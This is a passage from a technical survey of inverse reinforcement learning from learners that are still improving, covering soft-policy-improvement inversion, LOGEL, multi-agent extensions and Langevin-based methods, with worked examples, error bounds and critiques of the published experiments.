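where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities in each state add up to 1. Better actions become more likely, but none has zero probability. The gap in value between two actions is now visible, because it equals $\alpha$ times the logarithm of the ratio of their new probabilities.

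### Inverting the update

Taking logarithms of the update gives

$$\alpha \ln \pi_2(a|s) = Q^{\pi_1}(s,a) - \alpha \ln Z(s)$$

The observer can calculate the left side, $\alpha \ln \pi_2$. The right side is the Q-value it wants minus $\alpha \ln Z(s)$, which is the same for every action in the state. Jacq and colleagues prove that adding a function of the state to a soft Q-function has the same effect as shaping the reward with that function. So $\alpha \ln \pi_2$ is a soft Q-function of the old policy, for the learner's reward shaped with $f(s) = -\alpha \ln Z(s)$.

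It remains to separate the immediate reward from the future. Putting $\alpha \ln \pi_2$ in place of $Q^{\pi_1}$ in the equation for the soft Q-function, and solving for the reward, gives

$$\bar r(s,a) = \alpha \ln \pi_2(a|s) + \alpha\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1(\cdot|s')\,\|\,\pi_2(\cdot|s'))\big]$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\ln(\pi_1/\pi_2)$ over the actions that $\pi_1$ takes. It is zero if the two policies agree and grows as they differ more.

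The first term is high for actions that the learner now favours, but the learner may favour an action for its immediate reward or for the value of the states that follow. The second term corrects for the value of those later states. Under the shaped reward, the value of following the old policy from $s'$ is exactly $-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}$, so adding $\alpha\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}$ removes the discounted value of the next state.

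### Two worked examples

Suppose an environment has one state and two actions, which give rewards of 1 and 0 and both lead back to the same state. The learner starts by choosing them equally often, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The future is the same after either action, so the Q-values differ by 1 and the odds of choosing the first action become $e^{1/0.5}$, or about 7.4 to 1. The new policy is about (0.881, 0.119).

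The observer calculates $0.5 \ln 0.881 = -0.063$ and $0.5 \ln 0.119 = -1.063$, which differ by 1, as the true rewards do. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the divergence of 0.434 adds 0.195 to both figures, giving recovered rewards of 0.132 and −0.868. Both are 0.868 below the true rewards, a constant shift that shaping allows.

The divergence term had no useful effect in that example because both actions led to the same state. Suppose instead that the learner starts in state A and moves to B or C, with no reward for either move. In B, one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. In C, both actions give 0. The episode then ends. If $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are the same as before and the learner initially chooses between the actions in each state with equal probability, the returns are as follows.

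| Route from A | True return | Return under recovered reward | Return if the observer leaves out the divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, then the action that pays 1 | 0.9 | −0.032 | −0.228 |
| B, then the action that pays 0 | 0 | −0.932 | −1.128 |
| C, then either action | 0 | −0.932 | −0.932 |

The recovered reward gives every route its true return minus 0.932, so the differences between routes are all correct. It assigns a higher reward to the move to B than to the move to C, although both have a true reward of zero, but the recovered rewards inside B are lower by just enough to compensate. Without the divergence term, the two routes whose true return is zero no longer receive equal returns.

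### Sensitivity to rare actions

These calculations use exact probabilities. In the one-state example, suppose the observer estimates the rare action's probability at 0.05 instead of 0.119. The recovered difference in reward is then $0.5 \ln(0.95/0.05)$, or about 1.47, so an error of 0.07 in the probability produces a 47% error in the reward difference. Overestimating the probability by the same amount gives 0.73. If the observer never sees the action and estimates its probability at zero, the recovered difference is infinite.

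Such errors are common in small samples. Over 20 visits to the state, the learner takes the rare action exactly once about 21% of the time, which gives the estimate of 0.05, and never takes it about 8% of the time. Reducing the standard error of the recovered difference to 0.05 takes about 950 visits. With fewer than five visits per square, as in the bundles of Sivakumar and colleagues, the rare action would be missing from the data more than half the time.

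A less random learner makes this worse. At a temperature of 0.1, the same difference in reward would make the worse action about 22,000 times less likely than the better one. The observer would probably watch thousands of visits without seeing the worse action, and could conclude only that it is much worse.

### What the observer has to know

The formula requires both policies in full, including the probabilities of actions the learner rarely takes. It also requires the environment's dynamics, meaning how likely each action is to lead to each next state, because the divergence term is an average over next states. In a deterministic environment, observing each action once in each state is enough to learn the dynamics.

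The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how much future value the observer subtracts to recover the reward. If the observer sets $\gamma$ too low, the recovered reward for reaching a state will still include some of that state's value.

An error in the temperature $\alpha$ does less damage. Because $\alpha$ multiplies the whole formula, an observer who assumes twice the true value recovers a reward twice as large. Doubling every reward does not change which policy has the highest ordinary return, but it gives reward more weight relative to entropy, so an agent trained on the doubled reward at the true temperature would act less randomly than it should.

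### The test with exact policies

Jacq and colleagues used this formula in their grid test. The grid is deterministic, with $\gamma = 0.96$ and $\alpha = 0.3$, and a small reward near the bottom left corner leads the agent along a path to the main reward at the bottom right. One update raised the learner's score from −19.7 to 0.72, while the observer's agent reached the optimum of 5.68. These scores include the entropy bonuses.

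The observer recovered enough of the reward to far outperform the learner because an update in every state reveals the relative value of every action, and the environment's dynamics relate those values across states. The learner had the same information in its Q-values but had used it for only one step of policy improvement.

In a second check, the observer also knew that the true reward depends only on the state. It searched for a state-only reward that shaping would turn into the recovered one. The reward it found matched the true reward up to a small constant, and an agent trained on it also reached 5.68. Both checks confirm the algebra, but in both the learner followed the assumed rule exactly and the observer estimated nothing from data.

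### Working from trajectories

When the observer has only a batch $D_k$ from each policy, the algorithm of Jacq and colleagues has four stages.

1. **Clone each policy.** The observer fits a policy to each batch by maximum likelihood, with an extra entropy term to keep the clone from becoming too deterministic.
2. **Fit the divergences.** For each update, a network $\rho_k(s)$ learns to predict $\ln(\hat\pi_k(a|s)/\hat\pi_{k+1}(a|s))$ from the state alone, using the pairs in $D_k$. The learner chose those actions with its $k$-th policy, so the best prediction is the average over that policy, which is the KL divergence.
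3. **Initialise the reward.** The observer sets the first guess at the reward to the logarithm of a policy cloned from the last batch.
4. **Fit one reward to all the updates.** The observer adjusts the reward $r_\phi$ and one shaping function $f_k$ per update to minimise

$$\sum_k \sum_{(s,a,s') \in D_k} \Big(\alpha \ln \hat\pi_{k+1}(a|s) + \alpha\gamma \rho_k(s') - r_\phi(s,a) - f_k(s) + \gamma f_k(s')\Big)^2$$

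The entropy term in the first stage protects against the infinite rewards that unseen actions would produce, but it also raises the probabilities of rare actions, which makes the recovered differences too small. The published formula subtracts the entropy from the objective that the observer maximises. This would make the clones more deterministic, so the minus sign is probably a misprint.

Jacq and colleagues found that training separate networks for the policies and the divergences made the targets less noisy and improved the recovered rewards. The observer also no longer needs a model of the dynamics, because it uses the next state observed after each action and the fit averages over many such cases.

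Each update needs its own shaping function because $-\alpha \ln Z(s)$ depends on the Q-values at the time of that update. These values rise as the learner improves, so two updates driven by the same reward produce differently shaped versions of it. If the observer averaged these versions, the differences in shaping would add to the error. Separate shaping functions absorb these differences, so $r_\phi$ only has to fit what the updates have in common.

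### Why the reward starts from imitation

The initialisation in the third stage is meant to avoid poor local solutions. Jacq and colleagues found that minimising the final loss directly in larger environments led to such solutions, whose rewards did not generalise to unfamiliar states.

Their remedy starts from the case where the last two policies are both optimal. The policies would then be identical, so the divergence would be zero and the reward would be $\alpha \ln \pi_K(a|s)$, where $\pi_K$ is the last policy. Cloning the last batch therefore gives a reasonable starting reward, which favors behaving as the learner finally did. The observer then corrects this reward using the earlier updates.

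In the robot experiments, the observer spent 3,000 training steps on the initial reward and only 1,000 on fitting it to the updates. Jacq and colleagues do not report how an agent performs with the initial reward alone, so it is unclear how much the learner's improvement added to what its last batch already showed.

In a test of the trajectory algorithm on the same grid, the learner made three soft policy improvements and the observer received 1,000 state-action pairs at each update. The learner's best policy scored 4.18. Agents trained on the recovered reward averaged 4.68 over ten runs, which is better than the learner but a full point below the optimum. Two likely causes of this gap are estimation error and the observer's assumption that the temperature was 0.7 when it was 0.3. The grid experiments also included learners that use other algorithms, to test what happens when the assumed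 learning rule is wrong.

### Results with simulated robots

The larger tests used four simulated robots with continuous movements: Reacher, an arm that reaches for a target; HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner; Ant, a four-legged walker; and Hopper. The learner trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient algorithm that does not make exact soft policy improvements. It ran 32 simulations in parallel, but the observer saw only one at each update.

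Jacq and colleagues chose, for each robot, which updates to show the observer. They then trained a new agent on the recovered reward for 30 updates, or about two million steps. On their scale, 0 is the first policy the observer saw and 1 is the last.

| Robot | Learner's updates shown to the observer | Final score of the new agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 10 to 20 | 1.54 ± 0.11 |
| HalfCheetah | 30 to 40 | 1.40 ± 0.25 |
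| Ant | 10 to 30, every fifth | 1.53 ± 0.60 |
| Hopper | 10 to 30, every fifth | −0.99 ± 0.78 |

On three of the four robots, the new agent's improvement was roughly 1.5 times the learner's improvement while the observer watched. Plain imitation would be expected to only about match the learner's improvement, so the recovered reward seems to have guided the new agent beyond the learner's behaviour. The Ant result is much less certain than the other two because its spread is so wide.

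The researchers stopped the learner early, so an agent can score above 1 without coming close to the best possible performance. The new agent also started as a clone of the learner and then trained for two million more steps. The paper does not include an agent trained on the true reward from the same start for the same number of steps, which would have shown how much improvement was still possible.

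For comparison, Jacq and colleagues list scores of 0.80 to 1.15 for two methods that learn from experts. They took these scores from other papers, where 1 is the score of a nearly optimal expert rather than a half-trained learner. As they acknowledge, the absolute scores behind the two scales differ, and the older methods aim only to match the demonstrator. The table therefore does not show that learning from a learner works better than learning from an expert.

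A known correction may fix the Hopper failure. Discriminator Actor-Critic, one of the two comparison methods, corrects for a bias that arises when an agent enters a state it cannot leave, and it scored 0.99 on Hopper. Jacq and colleagues suggest adding such a correction. Their explanation is that the observer mistook the fallen position for a rewarding one. For that to be right, the robot must still have been falling often after its tenth update, because the observer saw nothing before then.

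### Several learners at once

*Multi-Agent Learning from Learners* (Caliskan, Chini and Maghsudi, 2023) extends the method to agents that learn in the same environment while observing one another. Its example is self-driving cars from two companies, one that prioritizes speed and another that prioritizes safety or energy efficiency. Each car can see what the other does but not the reward behind it. Earlier multi-agent methods usually assumed that the agents had reached an equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing its policy alone, but cars that are still learning have probably not reached one.

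The method places no restriction on how the agents' rewards are related, so the agents can cooperate, compete or do some of both. It assumes that every agent sees all states and actions, and that all agents make soft policy improvements at the same time and keep their policies fixed between updates. Between updates, each agent can therefore treat the others as part of the environment, which reduces the problem to the single-learner case.

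The inversion has the same form as before, except that it recovers an agent's reward for each of its own actions averaged over what the other agents do. If changing lanes is good when the neighbouring car brakes and bad when it accelerates, one update gives only the average under the neighbour's current policy. Later updates give different averages because the neighbour's policy has changed. Caliskan and colleagues fit one reward for combinations of actions to the whole series of updates, which could in principle separate the two cases.

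When agents update simultaneously, an update can also leave an agent worse off. A soft policy improvement never lowers an action's soft Q-value if the environment stays fixed, but here each agent adapts to the others' current policies while they are changing them too. The inversion still works because it depends on how the agents calculate their updates, not on whether the updates help.

### Predicting the next update

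Caliskan and colleagues use the recovered rewards to predict how other agents' policies will change. After each round, an agent clones the others' current policies from their latest trajectories and adjusts its estimates of their rewards. It then uses these estimates to calculate the others' soft Q-values and applies the soft update to predict their next policies.

The prediction doubles as a test of the reward that does not require anyone to know the true one. Caliskan and colleagues prove that if the predicted and actual logarithms of every action's probability differ by less than $\delta$ in every state, then the recovered reward is accurate to within

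$$\varepsilon = \delta\alpha(1+\gamma)$$

up to shaping. The reason is short. An error of $\delta$ in a log-probability corresponds to an error of at most $\alpha\delta$ in a soft Q-value, once shaping has absorbed any error common to all actions in a state. The reward is the Q-value of an action minus $\gamma$ times an average of Q-values at the next state, so its error is at most $\alpha\delta + \gamma\alpha\delta$. With several agents, the bound applies to the reward averaged over the others' actions.

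In the one-state example, an observer who recovered a difference of 1.47 would predict a probability of 0.05 for the rare action, and the learner would then take it with probability 0.119. The logarithms of these two probabilities differ by 0.87, so the bound is about 0.83, but the actual error is only 0.24 per action after the best constant shift.

The condition is hard to meet because it covers every action in every state, however rare. A second bound replaces it with a limit on the KL divergence between the actual and predicted policies, which is easier to estimate. But the permitted error grows with the number of actions and exponentially with the range of the true rewards, so the bound can be extremely loose when the temperature is low. Conversely, a third bound limits the error in the prediction given the error in the reward. It weakens as the temperature falls or the discount factor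 approaches 1.

Caliskan and colleagues state that these bounds are new even for a single learner. The bounds don't cover how many trajectories an observer needs. The observer also never sees the next policy, only a clone of it, so cloning errors can make a good reward look bad or a bad one look good.

### Results on a three-by-three grid

The experiments with several agents are small, with two agents on a three-by-three grid. Both start in the top left corner and try to reach the bottom right, and each can move in four directions or stay put. In one version, both also want to keep away from each other. In the other, one wants to stay close while its partner wants to keep away. The observers know how moves work, and the agents make ten rounds of updates.

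Caliskan and colleagues measured the correlation between the recovered and true rewards, where 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.54 when both agents had the same kind of reward and 0.44 when they had different kinds. With a correlation of 0.54, a straight-line fit explains only about 29% of the variation, though Caliskan and colleagues describe these correlations as high.

Part of that match comes from the goal that the two kinds of reward share. When Caliskan and colleagues compared each estimate with the wrong kind of reward, the correlations were still 0.32 and 0.40, against 0.47 and 0.55 for the right kind. The method therefore only weakly distinguishes the agents' attitudes to each other.

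A lack of data is unlikely to be the main reason. The two agents can occupy 81 combinations of positions and choose from 25 combinations of actions, which makes 2,025 cases. The published settings list 3,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, which averages about 1,500 steps per case even if that is the total for all ten rounds. However, the agents may visit some cases far more often than others. Correlation also counts harmless shaping as error, so it may understate how useful the recovered rewards are. A retraining test would help to settle this, but the paper does not report one, or the accuracy of the predicted updates.

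### The same inversion applied to experts

Later work has used the inversion to turn an expert's cloned policy into a reward. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023), which cites Jacq and colleagues on shaping, starts from a policy $q$ cloned from demonstrations and a prior policy $p$, which represents behaviour before any demonstrations. Its reward is

$$\alpha\big(\ln q(a|s) - \ln p(a|s)\big)$$

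The cloned policy is optimal for this reward if the objective also penalizes departures from the prior. An agent can therefore start from the clone and use the reward to improve with further practice. The method treats the clone as the end of learning, so there is no divergence between successive policies. With a uniform prior, this reward matches the initial reward that Jacq and colleagues use, apart from a constant.

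The prior also helps with unfamiliar states. The method requires the clone to match the prior wherever there are no demonstrations, which makes the reward there zero instead of arbitrary. An observer of a learner could do the same for states the learner rarely visits, though a reward of zero there would reflect a lack of evidence rather than the learner's indifference.

*Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) adapts the method to fine-tune large behaviour models, which are large policies trained to imitate demonstrations. It describes the reward as an incentive to follow the demonstrations and return to them after straying. This reward suits a good demonstrator, but if the demonstrator is still learning, it would also reward the demonstrator's early mistakes.

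## Recovering the reward from policy-gradient steps

Each policy-gradient step moves the policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected return. The observer therefore recovers the reward by comparing the learner's parameters, rather than the action probabilities it compares when inverting a soft policy improvement.

Ramponi and colleagues call their method for learners that take policy-gradient steps LOGEL, short for Learning Observing a Gradient not-Expert Learner. The observer predicts how the learner's parameters would have moved under each candidate reward and picks the reward for which the predicted moves best match the actual ones. The observer can use a step even if it was too long and lowered the return, because its direction still depends on the reward.

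### A reward built from known features

LOGEL assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of $q$ features that the observer chooses in advance:

$$r_\omega(s,a) = \omega_1 \phi_1(s,a) + \dots + \omega_q \phi_q(s,a) = \omega^\top \phi(s,a)$$

In a grid, a feature might be 1 on the squares of one area and 0 elsewhere. The observer knows the features $\phi$ and infers the weights $\omega$.

The expected return is then also a weighted sum, $\omega^\top \psi(\theta)$. Here $\psi(\theta)$ is the vector of *feature expectations*, the discounted total of each feature that a policy with parameters $\theta$ collects on average. The gradient of the expected return is $\nabla\psi(\theta)\,\omega$. The Jacobian $\nabla\psi(\theta)$ has a row for each of the $d$ policy parameters and a column for each feature. Each entry is the rate at which the expected total of its column's feature changes with its row's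 parameter.

A policy-gradient step with learning rate $\alpha_t$ (not the temperature of the soft updates) therefore satisfies

$$\Delta_t = \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t = \alpha_t \nabla\psi(\theta_t)\, \omega$$

If the observer knows everything here except $\omega$, each step supplies $d$ linear equations in $q$ unknowns. LOGEL solves the equations from all $m$ steps together by least squares:

$$\hat\omega = \left(\sum_{t=1}^m \alpha_t^2\, \nabla\psi_t^\top \nabla\psi_t\right)^{-1} \sum_{t=1}^m \alpha_t\, \nabla\psi_t^\top \Delta_t$$

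The observer can estimate the Jacobian from trajectories, using standard policy-gradient estimators with a feature in place of the reward:

$$\nabla\psi_j(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \phi_j(s_t,a_t) \sum_{l \le t} \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(a_l|s_l)\right]$$

Whenever the feature occurs, this formula credits every action the learner has taken so far. It requires the states, the actions and the policy, but not the rewards or a model of the environment.

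### When the weights have a unique solution

The matrix in the least-squares formula must have full rank to be invertible, which means that every change to the weights must alter at least one predicted step. Two features that always occur together violate this condition, because the observer can move weight from one to the other without changing the predictions. A combination of features that amounts to potential-based shaping also violates it, because shaping adds the same amount to every policy's expected return and so has zero gradient.

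A single step can satisfy the condition only if the policy has at least as many parameters as the reward has features. Several steps together may satisfy it even if no single step does. In their preprint, Ramponi and colleagues required the weighted sum of the Jacobians themselves to have full rank. This is stricter than necessary because two Jacobians can cancel in that sum even though each carries information. The published version instead applies the condition to the matrix that the formula inverts.

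If the matrix is singular or nearly so, the observer can add a penalty on the size of the weights. The formula then always has a solution, but the penalty determines any part of the weights that the learner's steps leave undetermined.

### How the gradient fades

Suppose a policy has one parameter $\theta$ and chooses the first of two actions with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The episode ends after one action, and the only feature is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. The true weight is 2 and the learning rate is 0.2.

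At $\theta = 0$ the learner picks each action half the time, so the Jacobian is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. With a learning rate of 0.2 and a reward weight of 2, the learner moves $\theta$ by $0.2 \times 0.25 \times 2 = 0.1$. The observer divides 0.1 by $0.2 \times 0.25$ and gets the right weight, 2. If the observer misjudges the move by 0.02, the estimated weight is off by $0.02 / (0.2 \times 0.25) = 0.4$.

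At $\theta = 4$ the learner already picks the first action 98% of the time. The Jacobian has fallen to about 0.0177, so the next step changes $\theta$ by only 0.007. The same error of 0.02 now shifts the estimated weight by about 5.7.

The parameter is also harder to estimate at $\theta = 4$, because the second action is rare. With 20,000 observed choices from the policy before the step and 20,000 from the policy after it, the standard error of the estimated change in $\theta$ is 0.02 at $\theta = 0$ and 0.075 at $\theta = 4$. The standard error of the weight rises from 0.4 to about 21.

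Combining several steps improves the reward estimate if the learner is still changing. Over ten early steps with a roughly constant gradient, errors in the intermediate policies nearly cancel, because each policy is the end of one step and the start of the next. An error of 0.02 in the total change shifts the estimated weight by only about 0.04.

With several features, the gradient can vanish while the Jacobian is still large. At a stationary point the gradient is zero, so $\nabla\psi(\theta)\,\omega = 0$ and the true weight vector lies in the Jacobian's null space. Ramponi and colleagues cite earlier methods for experts that use this fact to search for weights that make the expert's gradient zero. LOGEL instead needs a gradient clearly different from zero, so it works best well before convergence.

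### Unknown parameters and learning rates

An observer who has only trajectories could in principle fit the first policy, all the learning rates and the reward weights at once by maximising the likelihood of the actions. But each policy depends on the previous one through a gradient, so the calculation would involve derivatives of the return up to order $m$. Ramponi and colleagues consider this impractical and split the problem into two parts.

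First, the observer clones the learner's policy from each labelled batch of trajectories by maximum likelihood. The differences between successive clones' parameters replace the true steps. Next, the observer alternates between two calculations until the results settle:

1. With the learning rates fixed, solve for the weights with the least-squares formula.
2. With the weights fixed, compute the predicted direction $g_t = \nabla\psi_t\,\omega$ for each step, and set the learning rate to

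$$\hat\alpha_t = \max\left(\varepsilon,\ \frac{g_t^\top \Delta_t}{g_t^\top g_t}\right)$$

The fraction is the multiple of $g_t$ that comes closest to the actual step. If the step goes against the predicted direction, the fraction is negative, and the observer replaces it with a small positive number $\varepsilon$. The step then has almost no influence on the next estimate of the weights. This is sensible if the step was noise, but if the current weights are wrong, the observer is discounting evidence against them. The fit depends only on the product of the learning rate and the weights, so the overall scale of the reward remains undetermined.

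Splitting the problem also discards information about how reliable each clone is. The least-squares stage treats all clones as equally reliable, although some come from less informative data. Ramponi and colleagues leave accounting for this uncertainty to future work.

### The two error bounds

The first theorem covers an observer who knows the parameters and learning rates and estimates the Jacobians from $n$ trajectories per policy. With high probability,

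$$\|\omega^L - \hat\omega\|_2 \le O\left(\frac{M}{\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{dq\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(dq)}{m}} + \sqrt{dq}\right)\right)$$

where $\omega^L$ is the learner's true weight vector, $M$ bounds the size of the Jacobians, $\lambda$ is a lower limit on the smallest eigenvalue of the estimated matrix, and $\delta$ is part of the probability of failure. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of trajectories. It grows when $\lambda$ is small, meaning that some combination of weights barely affects the predicted steps.

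Observing more learning steps reduces only the first term in the brackets. For a policy with 100 parameters and a reward with 5 features, that term is 2.5 after one step, while the second stays at 22.4. With $\lambda$ fixed, going from one step to ten lowers the bound by about 7%, whereas using ten times as many trajectories per policy lowers it by 68%.

Ramponi and colleagues describe the part that remains as an intrinsic bias due to error in the gradient estimates. Noise in the quantity that a regression uses as its input, here the Jacobian, typically pulls the estimated coefficients towards zero. In the one-parameter example, suppose the observer's estimates of the Jacobian scatter around 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over many steps, the estimated weight settles at

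$$2 \times \frac{0.25^2}{0.25^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 1.72$$

More steps make the observer more certain of 1.72, but only better Jacobian estimates move the estimate towards 2. With several features, the noise can affect some weights more than others and so distort their ratios.

The second theorem includes the error from cloning. It covers one step with a learning rate of 1, for policies that draw an action from a normal distribution whose mean is a weighted sum of state features. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

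$$\|\omega^L - \hat\omega\|_2 \le O\left(\frac{M + M_S^2 M_R}{\sigma_{\min}(\nabla\psi)}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n\eta}}\right)$$

$M_S$ bounds the state features and $M_R$ bounds the reward features. The number $\eta$ is large if the learner visited a wide enough variety of states for the observer to determine every policy parameter. The smallest singular value of the Jacobian, $\sigma_{\min}(\nabla\psi)$, measures how strongly the step responds to the combination of reward weights that affects it least. This value approaches zero near a stationary point, so the bound grows without limit as the learner converges.

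Neither theorem covers estimated learning rates. The first makes no assumption about the form of the policy, so it applies to a neural network if the observer knows the network's parameters. The second allows for cloning but does not extend to neural networks, even though the observer has to clone neural networks in LOGEL's larger experiments.

### The grid test with known parameters

Ramponi and colleagues first tested the regression without cloning, giving the observer the exact policy parameters so that it had to estimate only the Jacobians. Their grid had five areas with reward weights of −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0, and the learner returned to the start whenever it reached the area with weight 0. The learner used a Boltzmann policy and G(PO)MDP, a standard gradient estimator.

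In one test, the observer saw a single learning step and between 5 and 50 trajectories. In the other, it saw between 2 and 10 steps, with only 5 trajectories of 20 moves per step. Over 20 runs, the recovered weights approached the true ones in both tests. One step was enough when the gradients were accurate, and several steps made up for noisy gradients. This result is more encouraging than the first theorem, in which additional steps help little.

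Ramponi and colleagues conclude that the fixed part of the bound does not affect the recovered weights in practice. A reviewer of their paper asked why, then, the difference between the recovered and true weights did not fall to zero. Bias from noisy Jacobians is one possible reason.

The features may be another problem. The five areas appear to cover the whole grid, so exactly one feature equals 1 at every moment. Adding the same number to all five weights then raises the return of every policy equally and leaves every learning step unchanged. The full-rank condition therefore fails, so any unique answer comes from sampling noise or a penalty on the weights.

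This problem is hard to see here because the true weights happen to average −0.4, close to the zero average that a small penalty would select. When both weight vectors are scaled to length 1, as Ramponi and colleagues do before comparing them, the distance between them is only about 0.10. If every true weight had been 5 points higher, the learner would have behaved the same way, but the distance would have been 0.82.

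Of LOGEL's experiments, only this test assumes known policy parameters, although Sivakumar and colleagues write that the experiments in general do. In the others, including a grid comparison across four learning algorithms, the observer cloned the policies from trajectories.

### Hopper, Reacher and a crossroads

The larger tests used Hopper and Reacher, two of the simulated robots from Jacq and colleagues' experiments. The learner trained with PPO, which does not take plain gradient steps, as Ramponi and colleagues acknowledge. It ran 16 simulations in parallel, and the observer saw learning steps 10 to 20.

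For Hopper, the observer had two features: the distance between the robot's previous and current positions, and the squared size of the action. For Reacher, it had 26 bell-shaped functions of the distance between the arm and its target, plus the squared size of the action. After recovering the weights, Ramponi and colleagues trained a new agent from the learner's initial policy and scored it on the true reward, averaging over ten runs.

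| Method | Hopper | Reacher |
|---|---|---|
| LOGEL | Recovers an effective reward | Recovers an effective reward, but the new agent learns more slowly |
| Soft-update method of Jacq and colleagues | Fails | Recovers an effective reward |
| T-REX, which learns from trajectories ranked from worst to best | Recovers an effective reward | Fails |

LOGEL was the only one of the three methods to succeed on both robots, but it started from features that already described the task, while the other two had to learn a neural-network reward. A reviewer suggested that this could easily explain the difference on Hopper. The suggestion is plausible because Jacq and colleagues suspect that the reward they recovered on Hopper favoured the fallen position, and a reward for distance travelled can hardly do that when a fallen robot barely moves. A fair comparison would give all three methods the same features.

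Two reviewers also noticed that the agent trained on LOGEL's Hopper reward did better than the learner trained on the true reward. A recovered reward can be easier to learn from, but the gap could also be noise, and the published paper does not explain it. The test measures only the new agent's score, so it does not show how close the recovered weights were to the true ones.

A preliminary driving experiment compares reward weights. A simulated car had to enter a busier road at a crossroads, and its reward had features for elapsed time, jerky acceleration, harsh braking and crashes. The learner adjusted a set of driving rules over ten updates, and the observer cloned these rules with a single linear layer.

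| Feature | Recovered weight | True weight |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.0401 | 0.0017 |
| Jerk | 0.0174 | 0.0003 |
| Harsh slowing | 0.0001 | 0.0000 |
| Crash | 0.9424 | 0.9980 |

Crashes dominate both sets of weights, which Ramponi and colleagues call quite similar, but the ratios differ greatly. If the weights are penalties, as the features suggest, a crash is as bad as about 590 time steps under the true reward but only about 24 under the recovered one. A car trained on the recovered reward would take far greater risks to save time.

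### Reconstructing the objective from observed gradients

A separate line of work does not use features. In *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, Krishnamurthy and Yin (2020) consider an observer who sees noisy gradients from many learners, or from one learner that repeatedly restarts at random points. The observer reconstructs the whole objective, $R(\theta)$, as a function of the learner's parameters $\theta$. For a reinforcement learner, $R(\theta)$ is the expected return of the policy with those parameters.

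The method is passive because the observer cannot choose where the learner evaluates its gradients. The observer keeps a point $x$ of its own in parameter space and updates it repeatedly:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \mu\left[K(\theta_k, x_k)\,\frac{\beta}{2}\,\hat g_k + \nabla p_0(x_k)\right]p_0(x_k) + \sqrt{\mu}\;p_0(x_k)\,n_k$$

Here $\hat g_k$ is the learner's noisy gradient at $\theta_k$, $\mu$ is a small step size, and $n_k$ is random noise. The kernel $K$ is large when $\theta_k$ is close to $x_k$ and nearly zero otherwise, so the observer mostly ignores gradients that the learner evaluated far from $x_k$. The density $p_0$ describes where the learner restarts, and the observer must know it in this version.

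The noise keeps $x$ from climbing to a peak and staying there, and in the long run $x$ visits each point with a frequency proportional to $\exp(\beta R(x))$. The logarithm of these frequencies therefore gives $R$, up to an unknown scale and an added constant. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, the observer can reconstruct the gradients from successive parameters by dividing each change by a step size.

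Snow and Krishnamurthy (2023), in *Finite-Sample Bounds for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Passive Langevin Dynamics*, bound the error after a finite run. With $k$ steps of size $\epsilon$, the distance between the distribution of $x$ and its target is of order

$$k\epsilon\sqrt{\epsilon} + e^{-k\epsilon}$$

As the total distance $k\epsilon$ grows, the second term falls but the first rises, so a more accurate answer needs many small steps. With the hidden constants set to 1 and $k\epsilon = 5$, the second term is 0.0067, and reducing the first to the same value takes about 2.8 million steps. Snow and Krishnamurthy also require the learner's noisy gradients to maintain a minimum average size and keep varying for as long as the observer watches.

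Choosing the kernel's width poses much the same problem as choosing the bundle size. A narrow kernel ignores most of the data, while a wide one mixes gradients from different places. The problem grows quickly with the number of parameters. If the kernel covers a tenth of each parameter's range, a random point falls within it one time in ten with one parameter but one time in a million with six. Krishnamurthy and Yin offer a version with several kernels for problems with many parameters.

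In *Malliavin Calculus for Counterfactual Gradient Estimation in Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Krishnamurthy and Snow (2026) remove the kernel. The observer needs the gradient at a chosen point, but the learner has zero probability of passing through exactly that point. Krishnamurthy and Snow rewrite the required average as a ratio of two ordinary averages over all the learner's paths, so the error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of paths. In the one-parameter case they work out, the observer must see both the gradient and the second derivative of the learner's loss along each path, which an observer with only states and actions cannot do.

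These methods also differ from LOGEL in what they infer. An observer who knows $R(\theta)$ knows which parameter settings earn a high return in the present environment, but not which states or actions the learner is rewarded for, so the observer could not use $R(\theta)$ to plan in a new environment.

### A reward network in place of features

Sivakumar and colleagues argue that good features are hard to choose. Bell-shaped functions like those in the Reacher test need suitable centres and widths, and a poor choice can favour some states over others before the observer has seen any data. They therefore return to rewards for individual states, replacing the weighted sum with a neural network $r_\phi(s')$ that predicts the reward for entering state $s'$.

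Bundle behaviour cloning first turns the unlabelled stream into a series of cloned policies with weights $\psi_1, \psi_2, \dots$ ($\psi$ no longer denotes feature expectations). The observer then trains the reward network to account for the differences $\psi_{k+1} - \psi_k$, assuming it knows the learner's update rule and learning rate. Unlike LOGEL, the network has no closed-form solution, so the observer trains it by gradient descent.

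Sivakumar and colleagues say that their learner uses REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm. In the update they print, each move changes the policy's parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, r(s_{t+1})\, \gamma^t\, \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$$

Standard REINFORCE multiplies the gradient at each step by the return from that step on, $G_t = r(s_{t+1}) + \gamma\, r(s_{t+2}) + \dots$, rather than by the immediate reward. A learner that followed the printed rule would ignore later rewards, even though they are often an action's main benefit.

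Suppose a route crosses two penalty squares and ends at the goal, with immediate rewards of −2, −2 and 20. The returns are about 16, 18 and 20, so a learner using standard REINFORCE reinforces the first move in proportion to 16. An observer who assumes the printed rule would attribute that reinforcement to the first square alone, and would infer a large positive reward for it instead of the true −2.

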